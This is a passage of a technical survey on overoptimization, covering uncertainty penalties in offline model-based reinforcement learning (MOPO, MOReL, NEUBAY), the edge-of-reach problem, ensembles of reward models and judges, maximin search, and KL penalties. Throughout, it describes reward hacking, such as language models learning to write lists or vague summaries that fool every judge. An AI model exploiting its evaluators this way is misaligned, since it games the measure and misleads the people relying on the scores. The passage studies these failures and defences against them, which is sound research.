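Trying out half-trained policies may be too dangerous in medicine or driving. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training a policy entirely from a fixed set of recordings. In the model-based version, the program first fits a world model to the recordings. The world model predicts the next state and the reward from an action and the current state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The program then trains the policy inside the world model. The policy can exploit the model's errors, as the Doom agent did, and no new data will arrive to correct them.

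Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, respond by changing the reward. If r(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s, and u(s, a) measures the uncertainty of the prediction, the policy trains on

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

The number λ sets how much reward the policy must expect to gain for an uncertain situation to be worth entering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, still gives this formula as the generic form of the penalty, with ensemble disagreement as the usual u. MOPO instead has each network in its ensemble predict an average outcome and a spread around it, and uses the largest of these spreads as u. Yu and colleagues also tried ensemble disagreement, which worked equally well on two standard tasks and somewhat worse on two that required unfamiliar movements.

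Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, instead divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. They train four models and treat a pair as unknown if any two models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. A policy that reaches an unknown pair goes to a special HALT state, where it receives a large negative reward for the rest of the episode.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens MOPO's penalty to pessimistic value iteration, a method from reinforcement learning theory. Ordinary value iteration estimates the reward to expect from each state by repeatedly adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows. The pessimistic version subtracts a margin for error at every update. In a small problem, the program can count how many times, n, each action was recorded in each state. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred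 times as much data makes it ten times smaller. With continuous positions and speeds, almost no state occurs twice, so designers use an ensemble instead of counts.

### Why a large enough penalty gives a guarantee

The return of a policy is its total expected reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is slightly less than 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 100.

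Suppose the world model controls the first j steps of an episode and reality controls the rest, and call the expected return W_j. Then W_0 is the true return, and W_j approaches the return predicted by the model as j grows. The model's total error is

(W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + (W_3 − W_2) + …

because everything between the two ends cancels. This is the telescoping argument that Yu and colleagues adapt from earlier work. Each bracket compares two episodes that differ in a single step, which the model controls in one and reality in the other. Let G(s, a) be the expected true value of the next state if the model chooses it, minus the expected true value if reality chooses it. Adding up the brackets gives

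predicted return − true return = γ × E[G(s_0, a_0) + γG(s_1, a_1) + γ²G(s_2, a_2) + …]

where the states and actions are those that the policy encounters inside the model. If λu(s, a) is at least γ|G(s, a)| at all of them, the penalties remove at least as much as the model's errors could have added. The penalized return is then never higher than the true return.

An invented example shows how small errors accumulate. A robot waits in front of a locked door. Waiting gives no reward, while the room behind the door gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so being in the room has a value of 100. The door never opens, but the model predicts a 1% chance that it will open at each step. The true return from waiting is therefore 0, while the predicted return is about 50. Here G is 1% of 100, or 1, at every step of waiting, so the penalty needs to be 0.99 per step. That penalty reduces the predicted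 return to exactly 0. With half the penalty, the predicted return is still about 25, and the search will choose waiting over a policy whose true return is 20.

The guarantee also limits how much true return the penalty can sacrifice. Let π be any policy and E(π) its expected total penalty. The model underestimates π's return by at most E(π), and the penalty subtracts another E(π), so π's penalized return is at least its true return minus 2E(π). The policy the search selects has a penalized return at least as high as π's, and its true return is at least as high as its penalized return. The selected policy's true return is therefore at most 2E(π) below π's. In particular, the selected policy can't be much worse than the policy that made the recordings, because the model should be accurate along that policy's usual paths.

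Since the bound covers every policy at once, it holds however long the search runs. The true return can still fall from its peak, but not below the best penalized return found so far. Suppose the search first finds a policy with a true return of 10 and a penalized return of 4, and later one with a true return of 6 and a penalized return of 5. It will switch to the later policy, and the true return will fall from 10 to 6.

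Real systems don't satisfy the condition. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty measure has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose. MOReL's theorem assumes that, throughout the known region, the model's error in the probability of any event is provably within some margin. At γ = 0.99, the theorem's bound exceeds the whole range of possible returns unless that margin is below about 1%. In practice, MOReL relies on disagreement among the four models instead of a proof.

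MOPO and MOReL also differ in how they treat a policy that briefly crosses an uncertain region. MOPO's penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which Yu and colleagues consider an advantage. But if the model wrongly predicts that one particular push is certain to open the door, the policy is penalized only for that step and then receives a reward of 1 per step in a room that the model simulates perfectly. The penalty on the push would have to be at least 99 to remove the incentive to exploit this error. MOReL would end the episode at the push, provided that the four models disagreed about it enough.

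### The original results

Yu et al. and Kidambi et al. tested their methods on simulated walking robots. The MuJoCo simulator stood in for the real world, and the world models learned to imitate it from recordings. In the most demanding tests, MOPO had to learn a task that the recordings did not show. One test gave it recordings of a two-legged "half-cheetah" running and required it to learn to jump while running. Its average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, and the unpenalized results varied greatly between runs. For a four-legged "ant" that had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, the average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. MOPO also succeeded at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90. On a standard half-cheetah dataset, the penalty made almost no difference to the average return.

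MOReL achieved the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. Kidambi and colleagues also measured the true return throughout training. Without pessimism, overoptimization could make the true return fall quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement on three of the four robots. With MOReL, the true return rose almost steadily and stayed level even after many more steps. The return in the pessimistic model never went far above the true return, as the theory predicts.

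### Failure with a perfect simulator

If these methods work by guarding against model errors, they should work better with an error-free model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. They used the training procedure of MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero and other methods of this kind reduce to the same procedure. In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, "mixed" ones from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" ones from both a half-trained and a fully trained policy. RAVL is the fix they propose.

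| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
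| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause lies in how these methods save on simulation. Prediction errors accumulate from step to step, so the program doesn't simulate whole episodes. It starts from a recorded state, simulates a short stretch of k steps, called a rollout, and relies on a learned value function for everything after that. The value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training repeatedly adjusts it towards the simulated reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

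Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. The update corrects the value at s, using the value at s′ without checking it. Suppose the recordings cover positions up to 10 metres along a track, the robot moves at most 1 metre per step, and rollouts last 5 steps. The robot can then get beyond 14 metres only on the last step of a rollout. A position of 14.5 metres will appear in the training data as s′ but never as s, so training uses its value without correcting it. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. If the value of such a state is too high, the error spreads back to the states that lead to it. The policy then moves toward the edge, because the values are highest there.

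They demonstrated the whole process with a point moving on a plane, using the true dynamics and 10-step rollouts, though a full episode has 30 steps. The true return improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began moving toward places with inflated values, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward. Performance didn't collapse when they inserted correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training. The simulator was flawless, so the overoptimization came from search exploiting the value function, which is a learned evaluator.

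The same thing seems to happen on the standard benchmark when the model is learned and uncertainty isn't penalized. Value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have justified them. Rewards in the simulated data stayed below 10, so false rewards from the model can't explain the growth. Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had been solving this problem by accident. Uncertainty tends to be greatest far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states are also found, so penalizing it kept policies away from those states too.

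RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) drops the penalty for model uncertainty and instead trains an ensemble of value functions, using the lowest of their estimates for the next state in each update. Where training has corrected the estimates, they are close together, so taking the lowest changes little. At edge-of-reach states, training has not corrected them, so they differ and the lowest is usually pessimistic. RAVL worked with the true dynamics on all nine datasets and roughly matched the best earlier methods with learned models.

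This result is consistent with the telescoping argument, which concerns the return of a whole episode in the penalized model. Short rollouts with a faulty value function do not measure that return. The result also does not show that model errors are harmless. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and they suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where models are less accurate. MOReL's learning curves need a separate explanation, because Kidambi and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy according to the returns of simulated episodes and depends less on a value function. It is still more likely that their unpenalized policies got worse because they exploited the model.

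### Averaging over models instead of fearing the worst

Pessimistic methods prepare the policy for the worst world that the recordings allow. RAMBO, for example, trains the world model to work against the policy. A Bayesian method instead assigns a probability to every plausible world and looks for the best average result. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in NEUBAY, which trains 100 world models on the same recordings, picks one at random for each rollout and applies no penalty for uncertainty. The policy has memory, so it can adapt to the world it is in. In effect, this is domain randomization with simulators that differ wherever the data are inconclusive.

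Ni and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. The first lever pays out half the time, while the second has an unknown payout rate and is never pulled in the recordings. The learned models disagree roughly ten times as much about the second lever as about the first. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the penalized agent always pulls the first lever, even if the second is far better. The Bayesian agent tries the second lever for a while and then settles on whichever seems better.

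Suppose the agent spends 10 of its 100 pulls on the second lever, then uses the better lever for the rest. If the second lever pays 90% of the time, the agent wins 90 times on average and the pessimist wins 50. If it pays 10% of the time, the agent wins 46 times on average and the pessimist still wins 50. Trying the second lever therefore risks 4 wins for a possible gain of 40. The calculation would be very different if a bad pull could destroy the machine.

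NEUBAY has no such penalty, so it uses long rollouts to keep value estimates from exploding. After H simulated steps, the value function's estimate of the remaining reward has weight γ^H. At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Longer rollouts therefore rely more on simulated rewards, and an inflated value estimate does less damage. However, prediction errors also accumulate over more steps. Ni and colleagues limit this with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each network and so caps how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions for the half-cheetah diverged after about 10 steps.

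NEUBAY still uses disagreement among the models to decide when to end a rollout, stopping when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. On nearly all tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

Stopping a rollout can be a form of pessimism, depending on what the program assumes about the rest of the episode. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending the simulated episode at an uncertain point, with no reward afterwards, is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model. This discourages visiting uncertain states only if continuing would have earned a positive reward. A robot that loses a point at every step could reduce its losses by reaching an uncertain state and ending the episode. NEUBAY instead uses the value function to estimate the rewards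 that would have followed, so stopping carries no automatic penalty.

NEUBAY achieved the highest average score yet on 7 of 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It averaged 80.1 on the 12 walking datasets of D4RL, the benchmark that MOPO also used, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On mazes navigated by an ant robot, it scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. It did relatively well with poor recordings and with recordings of moderate quality and reasonable variety, ranking among the best methods on 5 of 11 and 5 of 7 datasets respectively. With narrow recordings of moderate quality, it ranked among the best on 3 of 15.

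Ni and colleagues also varied one setting at a time. NeoRL is a second benchmark with the same walking robots and less varied recordings.

| Version of NEUBAY | Average on D4RL walking | Average on NeoRL walking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (100 models, no penalty, stop at maximum recorded uncertainty) | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| Small penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| Large penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 |
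| Stop at 99th percentile of recorded uncertainty | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Stop at 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 |

Stopping rollouts early did the most damage. When rollouts were short, value estimates rose far above the returns the policies achieved, as the edge-of-reach argument would predict. The effect of adding a penalty varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but on the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, even a tiny penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. The recordings alone may not show whether a small penalty will help or hurt on a given task.

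### Longer rollouts and longer training

A longer rollout doesn't by itself change whether a penalty outweighs a false reward. If an exploit gains 1 per step and the penalty is 2 per step, the total penalty still exceeds the total gain after 500 steps. If the penalty is only half the gain, the exploit looks better as the rollout gets longer. The penalty keeps working as long as uncertainty rises at least as fast as the error at every point the policy can reach.

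Penalizing uncertain predictions fails when the models are wrong but agree with one another. Suppose every recording shows a robot arm lifting empty boxes, and weight isn't among the models' inputs. All the models will predict that a full box rises just as easily. Because they disagree so little, MOPO deducts almost nothing, MOReL classifies the situation as known and NEUBAY continues the rollout. Averaging over a hundred models doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake. Further training then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well because of that mistake. A single real trial with a full box would reveal the mistake, which is the advantage of the transferability approach.

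MOReL's learning curves are the best evidence here that a penalty can keep working during longer training, but they come from four simulated robots and one type of dataset. NEUBAY's results are harder to interpret because some of its stability may come from applying less search pressure. On seven datasets, it did best when the part of the network that handles memory learned extremely slowly, and Ni and colleagues suggest that slow learning helps by limiting overestimation.

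Ni and colleagues also chose NEUBAY's learning rate and its mix of real and simulated data separately for each dataset, by testing the trained policies in the true environment. This is common on these benchmarks, and the competing methods do it too. A hospital or car maker that had only recorded data couldn't run those tests, so it would have to choose its settings without knowing whether a policy had begun to exploit the model.

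## Ensembles of reward models and judges

An ensemble can guard against errors in an evaluator as well as in a world model. When a search chooses among answers written by a language model, the evaluator is often a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The evaluator may also be a language model that grades answers according to written instructions, and an ensemble can include either kind.

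### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine several judges is to take the mean of their scores. A worst-case rule takes the lowest score instead. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean, for example λ times the variance of the scores, much as MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The table applies these rules to invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five judges' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
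|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploit, one judge slightly fooled | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Exploit, one judge badly fooled | 19, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 7 | 4 | −11 |
| Exploit, all judges fooled | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Better answer that one judge dislikes | 3, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

A search that relied on the first judge alone would prefer any of the three exploits to the good answer. The mean rejects the mild exploit because four judges outweigh one, but a large enough error by a single judge can still raise an exploit's mean above the good answer's. The other two rules reject both exploits that fool only one judge. Because they are more cautious, they also reject the better answer in the last row. None of the rules rejects an exploit that fools every judge.

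Before combining scores, a designer has to put the judges on a common scale. Training a reward model on pairs of answers fixes only the difference between their scores, so one model may score every answer to a question 3 points lower than the others do. That model would then give the lowest score every time.

### How much error the mean removes

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ. The sum of J errors then has J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the averaged error:

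σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of one judge's variance. Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second rises towards the correlation. A hundred judges would still leave 0.505, and no number could bring it below 0.5. Five such judges reduce the variance only as much as 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones would, and an unlimited number only as much as two. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes.

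The benefit to a search is smaller still. In the earlier model where quality and error had equal variance, the best of 1,000 candidates had an average true score of 2.29. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 would raise this to 2.56, and an unlimited number to 2.65.

### What disagreement leaves out

Let D be the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If no judge is consistently harsher than another on a given question, the expected value of D is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For the same five judges, this is 0.4σ². Averaging their scores reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.6σ², so the expected value of D equals the variance that averaging removes.

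Judging a panel by its disagreement, D, can make a less accurate panel look safer than a more accurate one. Each judge's error has a part shared by the whole panel and an independent part. In one panel of five, the shared part has variance 0.9 and each independent part has variance 0.1. The judges hardly disagree (D averages 0.08), but the error variance of their mean score is 0.92. In a second panel of five, the shared part has variance 0.1 and each independent part has variance 0.9. D is nine times as large, averaging 0.72, but the mean's error variance is only 0.28.

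Scores alone cannot reveal the error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives answer A 8 points and answer B 6. The judges may be right, or A may be worth 6 and B 8, with every judge overrating A by 2 and underrating B by 2. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so no calculation based only on the scores can tell which is correct. Afrin and Shihab prove this result in general. To estimate shared error, a designer needs either outside evidence, such as the known answer to a maths problem, or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

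When a stronger judge stands in for the truth, its own errors distort the measurement of the panel's error. If a designer subtracts the judge's score from each panel member's score, the judge's noise enters every difference and looks like shared error. In one simulation, the panel's averaged error had a true variance of 0.625, but a reference judge with an error variance of 0.5 raised the estimate to 1.121. Using two reference judges brought the estimate back to 0.623, because the covariance between the two sets of differences leaves out each reference judge's noise.

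That correction works only if the reference judges' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, which is not guaranteed with real judges. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible references. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

### A limit on overstatement, and its conditions

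For a best-of-N search that draws K candidates, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected gap between the winner's panel score and its true quality:

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

Here b is the panel's average offset on the question, which is harmless because it is the same for every candidate, and v limits the spread of the averaged error. With v = 0.6, the second term is 1.66 for ten candidates, 2.88 for a thousand and 4.07 for a million. On average, the winner's quality falls short of that of the best candidate in the pool by at most twice the second term.

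Let z be a candidate's averaged error without the offset. The bound requires the average of e^(az) to be at most e^(a²v/2) for every number a, so z averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The errors of different candidates don't have to be independent.

The proof uses the fact that, apart from the offset, the winner's overstatement can't exceed the largest error in the pool, M. For any positive a, e^(aM) is at most the sum of e^(az) over all K candidates, and that sum averages at most K × e^(a²v/2). The average of M is therefore at most (log K)/a + av/2. This bound is smallest at a = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K).

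Measuring the variance of a panel's errors isn't enough to determine v. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that the whole panel overrates by 10 points. It adds only about 0.01 to the variance, but the condition on the tails then requires v to be at least 5.4. A designer who used the measured variance of about 0.6 for v would calculate a limit of 3.3 points for 10,000 candidates. Since the search would find the exploit 63% of the time, the true average would be above 6.

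Many searches also use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The bound still holds if each new candidate meets the same condition given everything the search has already seen, but this is hard to meet. If early scores show that the panel overrates answers with bullet points, and the search then proposes more such answers, the next error no longer averages zero. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeatedly training a policy against its judges can break the condition in this way.

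They also derived a guarantee that replaces the assumption about tails with known limits on the scores and a measured variance. They tested it on school maths problems, measuring the variance from 80 pairs of answers. For all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates, the guarantee was no better than the limit set by the scoring scale. A useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs.

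### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles under heavy search. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, and its scores were treated as the true ones. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, using the same data and pretrained network for all five and varying only the random seed. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree about that much.

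The experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers per question. With flipped labels, optimizing against the mean led to overoptimization, but optimizing against the worst-case rule or the variance penalty did not. All three rules outperformed the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with flipped ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two conservative rules reduced it over 3,000 training steps but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably. With the small penalty, the ensembles' results remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps.

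The judges' disagreement during training supports the explanation that the policy was exploiting individual judges. When a policy trained on the mean with flipped labels, the variance of the judges' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. However, the experiment treated the larger reward model's scores as the truth, so an exploit that earned high scores from both it and the five small models would have looked like real progress.

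Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, to compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed under search. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% if they did not. A model also tended to overrate summaries picked by a model with the same pretraining.

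Ensembles with varied pretraining were a better defence than ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model preferred the best of 64 summaries to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when the best was selected using a single reward model, 87.3% using five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% using five that differed in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning produced clear overoptimization. The table gives results for a dialogue assistant trained against the smallest reward models and again scored by the larger reward model. A weaker penalty for departing from the original model allows more search.

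| Weight of the penalty | Single reward model | Mean of five, different fine-tuning | Mean of five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Pretraining diversity raised the peak score and reduced the later decline, but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, scores for runs using the mean of either kind of ensemble were still rising at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01. However, the larger reward model that scored these runs was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation by a separate language-model judge that was not trained on that data showed more overoptimization.

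Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that worked on every member of the ensemble. The assistant learned to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Models trained for summary quality came to write summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the original. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The researchers suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty in borderline cases but underestimate it far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

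### Does the weighting matter?

Coste and colleagues found the conservative rules safer than the mean, while Eisenstein and colleagues found the mean usually at least as good as any other rule. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on school maths problems with known answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models from three families scored them. Only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32, so no rule could have got more than 44 right.

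| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on separate data | 9 |
| CARE, which models the judges' shared biases | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize error variance | 13 |

None of these differences from the plain mean is statistically reliable. Panels of five judges did select a correct answer more often than single judges did on average, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging had a clearer effect on the winner's inflated score. On a scale where a correct answer counts as 1, five judges overstated the winner's score by 0.107 less than single judges did.

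An earlier test by the same researchers showed a similar pattern. Using four judges instead of one reduced the winner's overstatement by 33% with one answer-writing model and 46% with another, but reduced the shortfall in quality by only 10% and 16%. The four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This may be an underestimate, because the test used another reward model as the ground truth, and that model's noise would have looked like error shared by the judges.

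The comparison of rules is too small to show which is best. Only 3% of the generated answers were correct, and the mean scored just one problem below the three highest-scoring rules. The comparison also stopped at 32 candidates, while Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500. A plain mean seems a reasonable choice when the search covers few candidates, but the evidence for a conservative rule comes from much larger searches.

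### Scoring partial solutions

A judge can also guide a search before any answer is complete. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a line of algebra. The search keeps several partial solutions, extends each in a few ways, scores the results and discards all but the best. This saves computation, but it exposes the search to the judge's errors at every step instead of once at the end.

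*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how these errors accumulate. The search cannot recover once it has discarded every partial solution that could still lead to the correct answer. If the risk of this is 3% at each step, the search has a 40% chance of still having such a solution after 30 steps.

The risk of keeping a flawed partial solution at a single step depends on how many flawed ones compete with the viable ones. Suppose the search keeps only the top scorer, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One viable partial solution deserves a score 2 points higher than its flawed rivals. A single rival would outscore it 8% of the time. The chance that at least one rival does so rises to 40% with 15 rivals and 62% with 63. A wider search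 may also find more viable partial solutions. With 4 viable ones among 64, the risk falls to 20%. Widening the search therefore helps only if the language model generates enough good continuations.

Keeping several partial solutions during a search gives some protection, because flawed ones must fill every place to crowd out the sound ones. But similar partial solutions often contain the same mistake, and if the judge overrates them all, they can take all the places.

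Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, selects partial solutions as a group. If s_i is the judge's score for partial solution i, and K_ij is the similarity between i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, the search looks for the group that maximizes

sum of s_i − B × √(sum of K_ij over all pairs in the group)

The second sum counts each pair in both orders and each partial solution's similarity to itself, which is 1. Suppose B is 0.5 and the search can keep two partial solutions. Two almost identical ones score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated one scores 0.70. The similar pair totals 1.78, and subtracting a penalty of about 0.5 × √4 = 1 leaves about 0.78. Pairing the top scorer with the unrelated one gives 1.60 − 0.5 × √2, or about 0.89, so the search keeps that pair. If the unrelated one had scored only 0.50, the search would have kept the similar pair.

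The penalty comes from assuming that the judge makes similar errors on similar partial solutions. If B is a correct bound on the size and variability of those errors, the penalty is the most by which the group's total score could be wrong. The search then maximizes the lowest total value that the group could actually have, hence the name "maximin". The arithmetic resembles that for a panel of judges. Similarity between partial solutions has the same role as correlation between judges' errors, and the errors are less likely to all be in the same direction when the partial solutions are varied.

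Two parts of this calculation rely on the judge that the search is meant to guard against. The similarities come from the process reward model's internal representation of each partial solution, and B comes from how much the model's scores vary within a solution. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that this way of setting B is a rule of thumb and not a consistent estimate. If the model represents two partial solutions as very different but makes the same mistake about both, the penalty will be too small.

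The experiments used maximin search with two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH-500 is harder, and the two AIME sets each contain 30 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at search widths of 16 and 64, where width is the maximum number of solutions in progress at once. "Plain" is the usual search that keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions.

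| Model and test | Best-of-N, 16 | Plain, 16 | Maximin, 16 | Best-of-N, 64 | Plain, 64 | Maximin, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
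| Phi, MATH-500 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Phi, AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Phi, AIME 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

At width 16, plain search did worse than best-of-N in six of the eight rows, although both used the same process reward model. This fits the argument that pruning at every step gives the judge's errors more chances to do harm. Maximin search matched or beat best-of-N in every row at both widths, and added only about 0.3% to the running time at width 16. It was also less sensitive to noise. In a test on 100 problems, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the judge's scores lowered the accuracy of plain search by 12.7% and that of maximin search by 1.4%.

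Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improved on plain search by 17–35% on average and outperformed the other methods in 14 of 16 settings, though four of those 14 were ties. The percentages are relative gains, and small changes on the hardest tests dominate them. For example, Qwen's rise from 8.9% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 is an 88% improvement, but it represents only two or three more problems out of 30.

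The gains also shrank as the width increased from 16 to 64. Averaged over the eight rows, the relative improvement over plain search fell from about 27% to 6%, and the absolute improvement fell from 2.8 to 1.4 percentage points. The reported range of 17–35% doesn't match the table at width 64. The paper's text gives a much larger gain for Phi on AIME 2024 at that width, from 6.7% to 13.3%, which may explain part of the difference.

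Plain search became more accurate in all eight rows as the width grew from 16 to 64, so it did not overoptimize over that range. The advantage of maximin search shrank because plain search was catching up. Joo and Klabjan tested no width above 64, so their results don't show whether the remaining advantage would disappear in a wider search or grow again if plain search began to overoptimize.

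## Staying close to a reference behaviour

Combining judges cannot correct an error they all share. Staying close to a reference policy can sometimes prevent the damage, even if nobody has detected the error. This works if the reference policy rarely produces outputs that exploit the error. For a language model, the reference policy is usually the model before the search or training began.

### A charge for departing from the reference

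The most common method charges a policy for its KL divergence from the reference policy. If π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of output y under the two policies, the divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

and training looks for the policy that maximizes

average proxy score − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

The number β sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Wang and colleagues give this objective as the standard one for training language models on human feedback.

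The penalty is largest when a policy often produces outputs that the reference policy almost never does. If the reference policy gives an output a probability of one in a million, a policy that produces it half the time adds about 6.6 nats to the penalty through that output. The penalty for dropping familiar outputs is much smaller. It is only about 0.7 nats for a policy that never produces outputs making up half of the reference policy's probability, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

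The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is its proxy score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. An exploit that is rare under the reference policy can therefore become common if its score is high enough. Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of one in 10,000, all other outputs score the same, and β is 1. The exploit makes up about 1.5% of the new policy's outputs if it scores 5 points higher than the others, and about half if it scores 9.2 points higher.

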